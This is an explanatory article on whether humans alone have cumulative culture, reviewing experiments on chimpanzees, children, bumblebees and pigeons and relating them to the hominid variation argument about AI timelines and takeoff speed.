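# Whether humans are a special case among animals in cumulative technology, and what this means for AI timelines

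## What cumulative culture is and why AI forecasters care about it

Humans and chimpanzees both use tools, but humans have developed theirs much further. At Bossou, in Guinea, chimpanzees crack oil palm nuts by placing a nut on one stone and hitting it with another. *Reliable long-term individual variation in wild chimpanzee technological efficiency* describes this as a task that takes both hands and three objects. Few animals do anything more complex with a tool, and young chimpanzees need many years to master it. *Impacted Bones* (2026) cites stone remains of nut-cracking from the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire that date back 4,300 years, and an estimate that the practice has lasted about 200 chimpanzee generations. Over the same period, humans went from making bronze axes to building rockets.

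Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives that descend from a common ancestor, rather than one from the other. *Humans and Chimpanzees Have a Common Ancestor*, a teaching resource from the American research institute HHMI, places that ancestor 6 to 7 million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *Generation Length* gives a preferred estimate of 7 to 8 million years, calculated from the measured ages of ape parents. All of these figures are small compared with the more than half a billion years that animals have existed.

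Many biologists and anthropologists think cumulative culture, the habit of building on what earlier generations worked out, sets the human lineage apart. Some AI forecasters are also interested in how humans acquired it. They argue that if a small biological change was enough to turn apes into a species that builds rockets, a small technical change might do something similar for AI.

### Social learning, culture and the ratchet

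Social learning is learning by watching, copying or being taught by others, as when an animal picks up a way to open nuts from a neighbour instead of working it out alone. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) adopts a definition of culture as behaviour that is typical of a group and rests on socially learned information. Not all social learning leads to culture. An animal that follows another to a patch of fruit has learned socially, but the fruit will soon be gone, so the group gains no lasting habit. For culture to form, animals must keep learning a behaviour from one another until it has spread through the group or passed to its young.

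By that definition, culture is common. Whiten and Rutz report it in all the main groups of vertebrates and, at least in the laboratory, in insects. Particular cases can still be hard to judge. For instance, researchers disagree about how much young chimpanzees learn nut-cracking from their elders and how much they work it out on their own by practice.

In cumulative culture, a group keeps improvements and builds on them until the result exceeds what one individual could invent. Retaining each improvement so that the next can start from it is called the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Most animal customs stay as they are once established. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but nobody has seen a meerkat improve on the habit. According to *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026), the psychologist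 Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain the gap between what human and animal cultures contain.

Bread is a simple, idealised example. One cook mixes ground grain with water, bakes it flat on a hot stone, and teaches her children to do the same. One of them leaves the dough standing overnight, finds that it rises, and starts doing it deliberately. A grandchild who grew up making risen bread discovers that adding a lump of yesterday's dough makes today's rise faster. Someone in the next generation builds a closed oven. That baker probably invented only the oven and inherited the rest. But if one generation doesn't teach its children about the saved lump, later bakers have to wait overnight again. Cumulative culture therefore depends heavily on transmission fidelity, meaning how accurately a skill passes from one individual to the next.

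### What should count as cumulative

Researchers have defined cumulative culture in many ways. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set out to bring order to the definitions, of which they considered 35 by the count of *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*. They extracted four core criteria, which they regard as necessary and sufficient:

1. An individual or group changes its behaviour, or something its behaviour produces.
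2. Others acquire the change through social learning.
3. The change improves performance, such as the sharpness of a blade or the directness of a route.
4. The first three steps repeat, so that improvement follows improvement.

The meerkats fail on the last of these. The bakers meet all four.

A stricter test is based on the behaviour that results. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson wrote in 1996 that human cultures accumulate behaviours that "no single human individual could invent on their own". For other animals, the test is whether any member of the species could have come up with the behaviour alone, given a lifetime to try.

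Which species qualify depends on the test. Mesoudi and Thornton found two animal studies that met all four core criteria, one on homing pigeons and one on the songs of zebra finches. In the pigeon study, experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a novice. Over five such generations, the birds' routes home became shorter than those of pigeons that flew alone or in unchanging pairs. Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, would add wild bighorn sheep, whose skill at following the spring growth uphill improved over decades. None of these species passes the stricter test. One lucky pigeon, for example, might find a fairly straight route home unaided. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, a paper on Japanese macaques, describes a review by Dean and colleagues that applied the stricter test, mostly to primates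 in the wild, and found no non-human species that passed.

Both tests have problems. The core criteria are easy to meet. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that even simulated travellers with no sophisticated communication or thought improve their routes from one generation to the next. The stricter test is very hard to carry out. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that experimenters can't isolate a person from birth to see what he or she invents, and that volunteers have already learned a great deal from their culture. The result can also depend on age. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an earlier experiment in which 40 four-year-olds, asked to build something very tall, never thought of a tripod, although children could make one after an adult had shown them. A tripod is therefore beyond a four-year-old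 working alone, but the same child may well be able to invent one alone twenty years later. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* is evidence against one school's view that apes never copy know-how from each other and that each individual reinvents it.

Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that the core criteria do not explain human success anyway, since pigeons meet them and pigeons do not run the planet. They list further features that they find in human culture and, as of 2018, in no other species:

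- Skills depend on earlier skills, as calculus does on arithmetic.
- One line of invention branches into several, so that hunters have both the bow and the spear-thrower.
- Inventors combine existing things into new ones.
- They find new uses for old things, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors.
- An invention creates a demand that did not exist before it, as the motor car did for rubber tyres.

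A pigeon's route, on the other hand, can only get straighter until it is straight. Open-endedness is the capacity of a culture to keep producing new kinds of things without running into a fixed limit. Derex reports that recent work puts open-endedness, rather than accumulation as such, at the centre of the comparison with animals. In an earlier paper, *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex drew a related distinction between getting better at exploiting the natural phenomena a group already uses and bringing new ones into use. Better baking stones would be progress of the first kind, while the use of yeast was progress of the second.

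So the claim that only humans have cumulative culture is false under the core criteria, but it fits the evidence much better under the stricter test or if open-endedness is required.

### Timelines, takeoff and discontinuity

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Takeoff is the period that follows, in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it, or transforms the world.

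Writing on Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure AI takeoff by its effects on physical technology, because terms such as "superintelligence" are hard to define. She supposes that by the middle of 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop technologies such as batteries, materials and robots. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself far beyond human ability within months, and technology that would have taken people centuries follows in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots and factories, so the same change takes years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect science to speed up modestly or not at all.

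These views share one date and differ only in what follows it, so a timeline does not determine the speed of a takeoff. AGI might arrive late, in 2070, and far exceed human ability within a month, or it might arrive early, in 2028, and take twenty years to change the economy. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI, arranges the possibilities in a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, also treats timelines and takeoff speed as separate things to forecast.

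Timelines and takeoff speed may still influence each other, but people disagree about the direction. Cotra thinks that if takeoff is slow, the first milestone will probably also come later. Altman's essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, instead suggests that early AGI would lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less of an overhang, a stock of unused resources (here, computing power) that allows a rapid gain once a missing ability appears. The essay also argues that a gradual transition gives the public and its institutions time to understand what is happening and put rules in place.

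A discontinuity is an advance far above what past progress would lead one to expect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by r points a year and a single advance lifts it J points above the trend, the discontinuity is J/r years. For example, a hypothetical chess program rated 200 points above a trend of 40 points a year would be a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts reports a real jump of a bit over five years in the record rating for chess programs in 2007. Choosing the trend line takes judgement, and the measure breaks down where there was no earlier progress. By this measure, the first roller coaster was an infinitely large discontinuity in the number of roller coasters.

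Progress can also be extremely fast without being discontinuous, if its curve steepens smoothly. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper describe a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff, which lets it multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. They say that if those AIs did AI research, vastly superhuman systems could follow in under a year.

### From apes to AI

The hominid variation argument connects the two subjects. Hominids are the great apes, humans included, together with their extinct relatives. AI Impacts gives the argument in a few sentences, and with its unspoken step written in, it runs:

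1. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, technology above all.
2. In evolutionary time, the distance between humans and other hominids is small.
3. So, somewhere on the approach to human-level intelligence, evolution produced a discontinuity in what intelligence achieves, if not in intelligence itself.
4. The development of AI resembles evolution in whatever respect produced that discontinuity.
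5. So AI may also improve discontinuously somewhere near human level.

The conclusion is about suddenness and gives no date, so someone could accept all five lines and expect AGI next year or next century. One reply from critics is that evolution was not selecting for technology for most of that history, whereas AI developers select for usefulness throughout.

Whether the argument works depends on three factual questions. The first is whether human capability made a discontinuous jump. The gap between living chimpanzees and living humans cannot settle this, because everything in between is extinct. Six million years allows about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, and a steady climb over all of them would leave the same gap as a leap near the end. The second question is what caused the jump, if there was one. The third is whether AI development shares that cause. A jump with a cause peculiar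 to primates on the savannah would have little bearing on computers.

There are two rival explanations for why humans accumulate technology. The individual-cognition explanation is that they do so mainly because each human reasons better than an ape. Mesoudi and Thornton attribute a view of this kind to some evolutionary psychologists, who trace complex human behaviour to genetically evolved thinking abilities. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that questions the value of general intelligence, describes how people who credit intelligence for human technology naturally come to see AGI as the next step on a path that began with stone tools.

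The cultural explanation is that humans accumulate technology mainly because they learn from each other better than apes do. Boyd and Richerson support this by observing that people with the same kind of brain live in the Kalahari desert, on the Arctic tundra and in the forests of Paraguay, each group using skills that the others lack. On this account, the ratchet works by pooling the discoveries of a whole group so that everyone benefits from everyone else's ingenuity, as *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes.

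AI Impacts does not settle which of the two explanations accounts for human success, and both could be partly true. Derex notes that groups can improve a technology by copying whoever does best, even if no one understands why it works, but that the experiments do not rule out that causal reasoning also contributes.

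## Laboratory tests of what animals and children learn from others

The individual-cognition explanation, that humans simply reason better than apes, implies that a toddler should beat a chimpanzee by a similar margin at most kinds of mental task. The cultural explanation, that the human advantage lies in learning from others, implies that a toddler should do much better than a chimpanzee at social tasks and about equally well at the rest.

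### The same tasks for toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Each participant spent three to five hours, spread over several days, on 16 tasks. Ten of these concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six concerned other individuals, and included following an experimenter's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. These are some of the scores that Herrmann and colleagues report, as the share of correct responses:

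| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' attention and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

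The totals fit the cultural explanation well, but some of the individual results fit it less well. Children beat chimpanzees on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be better reasoning, which would favour the individual-cognition explanation.

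The social total also depends heavily on learning from a demonstration, which the experimenters measured with only three trials. Without those trials, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Guessing may also have hidden differences on the physical tasks, because it narrows the gap between good and bad performers' scores. A lucky guess could succeed on nine in ten of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

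A tie between a two-year-old child and a ten-year-old chimpanzee shows roughly where human physical reasoning starts, and everyone agrees that it develops much further. Herrmann and colleagues think most of that development comes from children absorbing their culture's knowledge. Brain growth could also be responsible, and a test at a single age can't separate the two explanations.

Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored much as apes do, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Chimpanzees have far richer tool traditions than baboons,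 so if the two score alike, the tasks probably miss something that matters for technology.

### A puzzle box with three stages

Learning one trick from an experimenter also falls short of building on what others have done. In 2012 Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to test this ability more directly with a puzzle box on which each solution extended the one before. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children. The box had two sets of controls, so two individuals could use it at once while others watched.

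The researchers gave the box to whole groups rather than to individuals. In two and a half hours, 15 of 35 children aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland, reached the third stage. Four groups of chimpanzees in Texas had 30 hours each, and one of the 33 animals reached the third stage. None of the capuchin monkeys in a group of about 20 in Strasbourg reached it in 53 hours. In four other chimpanzee groups, the experimenters trained one female to solve all three stages and then let the others watch her, but this made little difference.

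The children did better than the animals and also behaved differently. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when a child told another what to do and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no comparable teaching by the chimpanzees or capuchins, and no animal voluntarily gave away food. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly matched what they saw others do. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had none of this support. The researchers also checked whether theft, bullying, inattention to low-ranking inventors or contentment with the first reward held the animals back, and found little evidence that any of them did.

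Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity together made cumulative learning possible. But in Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban pointed out that the findings are mostly correlations, and suggested repeating the experiment with children who are not allowed to speak to each other. In the same article, the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that it is much harder to show that an ability is absent than that it is present. He also doubted that the children's stickers were equivalent to the animals' food rewards, since a sticker has largely symbolic value and food matters to any animal.

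More damagingly, nobody had checked what a child could do alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, who included two members of the original team, ran that control in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020). They found that children can reach the final stage without any social support, so the box fails the stricter test of cumulative culture. They conclude that the box suits definitions of cumulative culture based on the process of improvement, but not those based on the product.

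The gap between the species is still very large, but the control makes it harder to interpret. If a three-year-old can solve the box alone and a chimpanzee usually can't in 30 hours, part of the children's advantage may be that they are better at puzzle boxes.

### Sticking with what works

An animal that has learned one method may also fail to adopt a better one. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box and practised it until it was routine. A high-ranking female then demonstrated a quicker way. Few switched while the old method still worked reasonably well, but after the experimenters made it much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that watched a skilled animal switched. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues,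 2022) reports a similar test of 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom adopted the better method.

Harrison and Whiten (2018), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) display limited behavioural flexibility*, found something similar when they gave 18 zoo chimpanzees a tube of juice and then narrowed the tube so that some methods of getting the juice stopped working. The chimpanzees used the effective methods more but kept trying the useless ones. This conservatism would slow cumulative improvement even if the animals could copy perfectly.

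Children can be conservative too, like apes. *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies* (2025) compared German children with children from two Central African societies, the BaYaka and the Bandongo. On problem-solving tasks, children in all three societies stuck more often to a method someone had shown them than to one they had found by trial and error. On navigation tasks, only the German children did. Learning from others can therefore make people less flexible, and results from children in one country may not hold for children in general.

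### Can animals copy what they could not invent?

Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed that apes reinvent each other's techniques instead of copying them. They argued that each species has a "zone of latent solutions", the set of behaviours that its members can invent individually if conditions are right. An ape that watches another may learn where to look or which objects are useful, but not the technique itself (the "know-how"). Humans do copy know-how, so they can keep an invention that most of them would never have made.

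If this is right, the ratchet cannot start in apes, because nothing outside the zone can spread. Supporters point out that captive apes with no relevant experience have invented behaviours, such as nut-cracking, that many researchers thought required copying. They also cite experiments in which apes failed to copy arbitrary human gestures. Critics have replied with experiments in which animals took up whichever of two foraging techniques they saw. But if untrained animals discover both techniques on their own, both are inside the zone, and the experiments are weak evidence that animals can copy anything outside it.

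A proper test takes a skill that animals fail to discover on their own and checks whether they can learn it from one of their own kind. Two teams published such tests on the same day in March 2024. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues studied 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Call, one of the three who proposed the hypothesis, was a co-author.

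The team built a machine that dispensed peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a spring-loaded drawer, held it open, put the ball in a hole in the drawer and let the drawer go back. A machine stood in each group's woodland enclosure for three months, with about 75 balls around it. The chimpanzees were interested, and each group once broke off the lid and took peanuts, but none of them worked the drawer. Keepers also found no balls in either machine during the following eight months, when the researchers were not monitoring it directly.

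The experimenters then took one middle- or high-ranking female from each group and trained her out of sight of the rest, for about 20 minutes a day on eight days. They let her explore the machine and gave her hints, for instance by pushing the drawer out from the human side and operating it with balls. She then used the machine in front of her group during 39 two-hour sessions over two months. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successes, but another, Renate, was close by for 406 successes and never managed one.

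To check whether the chimpanzees had learned from others rather than on their own, the team tested whether the order in which they learned followed the record of who had watched whom. Their model multiplies an animal's basic rate of solving the task alone by 1 + *sn*, where *n* is the number of successes it has seen and *s* is the strength of social learning. The team estimated *s* to be at least 0.461. After seeing ten successes, a chimpanzee would therefore learn at least about 5.6 times as fast (1 + 10 × 0.461) as a similar animal that had seen none. A model with no social learning fitted the data much worse.

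Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can learn from others something they can't readily invent. They leave open whether the animals copied know-how or picked up simpler cues, such as which objects to use. The researchers also changed the set-up for the demonstrations, moving the machine to the mesh of the indoor quarters and having a person supply the peanuts. No group had the machine in its new position without a demonstrator, so the experiment can't rule out that the move itself helped a little.

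In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a small box with sugar solution under a rotating lid. A bee could open the lid by pushing a red tab, but it first had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened a box. In two other colonies without a demonstrator, 13 bees had taught themselves to open an earlier box that needed only one push.

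Even the demonstrators were hard to train. Each bee took about two days, and they would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a reward under it, which they gradually removed. The researchers then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside a demonstrator, one pair at a time, for at most 13.3 hours. Five learned to open the box, although none had received a reward for the first push.

All five bees that succeeded had learned from demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes succeeded. The sample is small, and if technique made no difference, all five learners would still come from the ten pairs with a squeezing demonstrator about one time in twelve. But the pattern suggests a simple mechanism that Bridges and colleagues describe. An observer that follows closely behind a squeezing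 bee makes much the same movement, and gets the reward soon enough afterwards to connect the two. This doesn't require imitation in the sense of understanding an action and reproducing it.

The bee experiment is stronger evidence than the chimpanzee one that an animal could not have found the solution in its lifetime. In one study, bumblebees foraged for about eight days on average and 22 at most, so the longest control lasted longer than a bee's foraging life. Chimpanzees can live for decades, so three or even eleven months is a small part of their lives. Bridges and colleagues still can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone.

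The two experiments count against the claim that only humans can learn socially what they fail to invent. They are less decisive about whether animals can copy know-how, since the bees apparently didn't need to. They also suggest that this ability, however it works, is not enough to produce cumulative culture. In temperate regions a bumblebee colony usually lasts for one generation, and the young queens that survive it have little chance to learn from experienced workers, so anything a colony had worked out would be lost each year.

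### Better routes without better ideas

Pigeons are almost the opposite case, since their routes improve, but perhaps without any bird recognising an improvement. *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups* (Sasaki and Biro, 2017) reports the pigeon experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton accepted as cumulative.

Researchers released homing pigeons 8.6 kilometres from their loft and tracked them by GPS. In each of ten chains, one bird flew home 12 times alone and then 12 times with a newcomer. The researchers then replaced the original bird with another newcomer, and continued this way for five generations. For comparison, ten single birds and ten fixed pairs were each meant to make 60 flights. Losses and separated pairs reduced these numbers, and only eight chains supplied data for the fifth generation.

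Routes at the end of the fifth generation were 1.2 kilometres shorter than at the end of the first. Over the same number of flights, the single birds shortened theirs by only 0.05 kilometres, and the fixed pairs lengthened theirs by 0.04. Routes were also more alike within a chain than between chains, even across three generations, which indicates that newcomers picked up the local route. Sasaki and Biro suggested that newcomers contribute new variations and that pairs keep only those that shorten the trip. They acknowledged that, unlike much of human culture, the routes became more efficient without becoming more complex.

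In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, Edwin Dalmaijer showed that the improvement does not require birds to judge anything. His simulated travellers chose each heading from a weighted mixture of four tendencies: to go roughly towards home, to stay near their partner, to follow remembered landmarks, and to avoid sharp turns.

With the settings that produced the most improvement, efficiency (the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled) rose by 0.091 per generation when newcomers replaced veterans, compared with about 0.00002 in fixed pairs. The difference comes from what Dalmaijer calls "regression to the goal". An experienced traveller tends to follow its old route, including the bends. A newcomer remembers no route, so its errors scatter around the true direction of home, and it is more often on the homeward side of the veteran.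 Because the two try to stay together, the newcomer pulls the veteran's path slightly straighter. It then memorises the new path, which the next newcomer straightens in turn. When Dalmaijer disabled homing, memory or the tendency to stay together, the improvement between generations almost disappeared.

A simulation can only show that such a mechanism is sufficient, and Dalmaijer notes that the model does not capture everything pigeons do. Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, used the birds' flight data to combine the routes that single pigeons had settled on into artificial chains under seven rules. Some rules required a bird to know which partner was more experienced or which route was shorter. The simplest rule was to average the two routes.

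Only averaging matched both the efficiency of the real chains and how much the experienced bird led. Three of the rules that relied on judging routes produced better routes than the pigeons did, which is a reason to doubt that the pigeons were selecting good ones. Under averaging, the latest bird accounts for half of the final route, the one before it for a quarter and the one before that for an eighth, so the influence of early birds fades quickly. By the fifth generation, the chain performed about as well as a flock of 2.1 birds averaging their routes equally. But the model assumes that birds apply each rule perfectly, and pigeons that tried to choose the better route but often chose wrongly might produce similar results.

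The pigeon result still stands, since the routes did get shorter and newcomers did inherit something, but the case that pigeons recognise an improvement and keep it is now weaker. Banerjee and colleagues argue that better performance over generations is not sufficient evidence of cultural transmission, because averaging alone cancels out errors whenever they scatter around the right answer. Few inventions improve this way, since averaging two bad boats would not normally produce a good one.

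One could also conclude that current definitions of cumulative culture are too loose. Dalmaijer (2022) raised this possibility in *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, an early version of the simulation paper, which said that the simulated travellers met all four core criteria. The published version drops the word "culture" and refers only to "cumulative route improvements".

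### Are the comparisons fair?

Critics have long argued that experiments like those of Herrmann and Dean favour children. People designed the tasks and, in Herrmann's battery, also gave the demonstrations, so the apes, unlike the children, had to watch a member of another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that it matters whether the partner in these tasks is a human or an ape. They add that the apes approached new people and objects more readily than the children did, so shyness can't explain the apes' low scores. They mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, which they relate to domestication. That comparison could equally support the critics, since a test on which dogs beat chimpanzees may partly measure how well an animal gets on with humans.

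Differences in upbringing are harder to rule out as an explanation. Three-year-olds in a Scottish nursery have handled plenty of doors, buttons and stickers, and adults have been showing them how things work all their lives. Even Herrmann's toddlers, who had not yet gone to school, had grown up in a culture and had been using language for about a year. Captive apes have had very different lives, and Harrison and Whiten cite evidence that rearing and housing affect how well chimpanzees solve problems. Dean and colleagues reply that wild chimpanzees and capuchins show no unambiguous cumulative culture either. This weakens the objection that captivity has damaged the animals, but it doesn't show how much of the children's performance comes from being human and how much from being brought up by humans.

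The 2024 experiments largely avoid this problem because they compare chimpanzees with chimpanzees and bees with bees. However, they test only one step of cumulative culture. Human trainers supplied the skill, and the experiments measured whether it spread. No chimpanzee or bee had to improve on what it learned and pass the improvement on, which would have to happen repeatedly for culture to accumulate. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner concludes that chimpanzees have the right elements for cumulative culture. She says that it is extremely rare outside humans, if it exists there at all, but that the data do not show that chimpanzees lack it completely.

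A failure in the laboratory is only weak evidence that a species lacks an ability. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, young children given an open-ended building task did not build on each other's work in the way the experimenters were looking for, even though humans have cumulative culture. The children may have been too young, or the task too short or too dull. The same explanations could apply to a chimpanzee that ignores a dial for 30 hours.

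Successes also need careful interpretation, because they depend on the control. The same paper discusses an experiment by McGuigan and colleagues in which groups of children solved levels of a puzzle box that children working alone did not. However, the lone children's testing time did not match the groups'. It isn't obvious whether a matching control should give a lone child as much time as each group member had or as much as all of them had together. The second is a harder test for the group, and a group that passes it has done more than add up its members' attempts.

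*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* argues that good experiments could in principle reveal which species have the capacities that support cumulative culture. The bee experiments have already made it unsafe to assume that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't invent themselves, and the pigeon studies have shown that some kinds of improvement require little thought. But experiments can't easily show what these capacities produce over centuries. The pigeon chains ran for only five generations of 12 flights each. Researchers would need field observations to learn whether animals add one improvement to another over decades.

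## Tools, songs and migration routes in wild animals

To prove that a wild animal's skill has accumulated, researchers would need a record of an early version, a later version, and animals that learned the first and improved it into the second. Such records exist for human axes and wheels. Chimpanzees make most of their tools from sticks and stems, which rot, and whales and sheep leave no tools. Field researchers therefore usually see only the finished skill and have to reconstruct how it developed.

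### Chimpanzee tool sets

After more than 30 years of field studies, the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that several chimpanzee techniques have a cumulative history. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* (Whiten, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), he compared groups at many field sites and interpreted local techniques as additions to skills that chimpanzees share more widely. For example, some chimpanzees steady the anvil with an extra stone when they crack nuts, and others dig wells and soak up the water with wads of leaves.

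Harrison and Whiten point out that this interpretation assumes that the animals learned the techniques from each other, that no chimpanzee could work out the whole technique alone, and that each step built on the last instead of being a separate invention. Whiten and Rutz report that capuchin monkeys have also cracked nuts with stones for over 3,000 years, but the great age of nut-cracking is weak evidence for the interpretation, because a custom can last that long without improving.

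In Loango National Park in Gabon, Boesch, Head and Robbins (2009) found that chimpanzees regularly use sets of three to five kinds of tool to take honey from bee nests. According to National Geographic's *Chimps use Swiss army toolkit to rob beehives*, the team collected more than 600 potential tools, and three independent observers sorted them into five types by the shape of the ends, signs of wear, and traces of soil or honey. The team saw only a few raids. The tools' shape, wear and residue are good evidence of what they are for, but don't show which tool came first, or whether chimpanzees once raided the same nests with fewer kinds of tool.

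The chimpanzees of the Goualougo Triangle have one of the largest known tool repertoires. *Chimpanzee tool technology in the Goualougo Triangle, Republic of Congo* lists 22 types of tool behaviour, including three tool sets. To reach an underground termite nest, a chimpanzee pushes a strong stick through hard soil to make a tunnel. It then pulls a long plant stem through its teeth to fray the end into a brush, and threads the stem down the tunnel to fish for termites. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* reports that 98% of the sticks used to make these tunnels come from a single plant species with straight, rigid branches, and that chimpanzees sometimes collect them tens of metres away, out of sight of the nest.

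According to *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species* (Gruber, Chimento and colleagues, 2022), experiments have confirmed that a frayed stem brings up more termites per dip than a plain one. Chimpanzees may have fished with plain stems first and learned to fray them later, but this history is a reconstruction.

Critics doubt that the brush needs any such history. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* argues that the case would fail if chimpanzees with no experience of the technique invented it, or if it turned up in an unconnected population. *Fluid dipping technology of chimpanzees in Comoé National Park, Ivory Coast* reports that chimpanzees across Africa use brush-tipped sticks, mostly to collect honey. That could mean they have invented the brush many times, or that it is very old and has spread widely.

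Researchers have watched chimpanzees improve a tradition and pass the improvement on, although it was a single step. Chimpanzees in many places use crushed leaves as a sponge for drinking. In the Budongo Forest in Uganda, observers saw a new version made of moss appear and spread from one animal to another. Gruber and colleagues attribute its success to moss sponges being quicker to make and holding more water.

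### Tracing tools through genes

Genes can help make up for the missing record by showing which chimpanzee groups have had contact. Males stay in the group where they were born, while females usually move to another group when they mature and take their skills with them. If chimpanzees can easily invent a technique, it should appear wherever it is useful, even in groups that have had no contact. A technique they rarely invent should occur mainly in groups with a history of contact.

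In 2024, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues tested this prediction in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*. Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation* describes the method. The team had genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities, covering all four subspecies. Relatives share long stretches of DNA that break into smaller pieces with each generation, and the team used these pieces to reconstruct about 5,000 years of ancestry. Genetic variants that occur in particular groups but are rare elsewhere let them trace links back about 15,000 years. The team then mapped 15 foraging behaviours, grouped by whether they need no tool, one tool or a tool set, and checked whether genetically linked groups also shared behaviours.

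The team found a clear link with past migration for tool sets, but none for the simplest behaviours. They also looked at pairs of sites where one had a tool set and the other had only a simpler version, usually some of its components. According to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, genetic markers indicated that females had once moved between such sites. The team concluded that chimpanzees had built the complex versions by adding to or modifying the simple ones.

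The contrast between simple and complex behaviours is more persuasive than the correlation alone. Neighbouring groups tend to share habitats as well as ancestors, so they might forage in similar ways even if they learned nothing from each other. But similar habitats should make simple behaviours match as well as complex ones.

The evidence that chimpanzees assembled the tool sets step by step is weaker. A group that inherited a whole tool set and forgot half of it would leave the same pattern as a group that never had the other half. The result for tool sets also depends on a small number of techniques, since the data cover only 15 behaviours in three classes. Chimpanzees can at least plausibly put components together. Whiten and colleagues describe a captive group in which one chimpanzee had learned to unscrew the valve on a tube and another had learned to drink through the tube, and each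 learned the other's step by watching.

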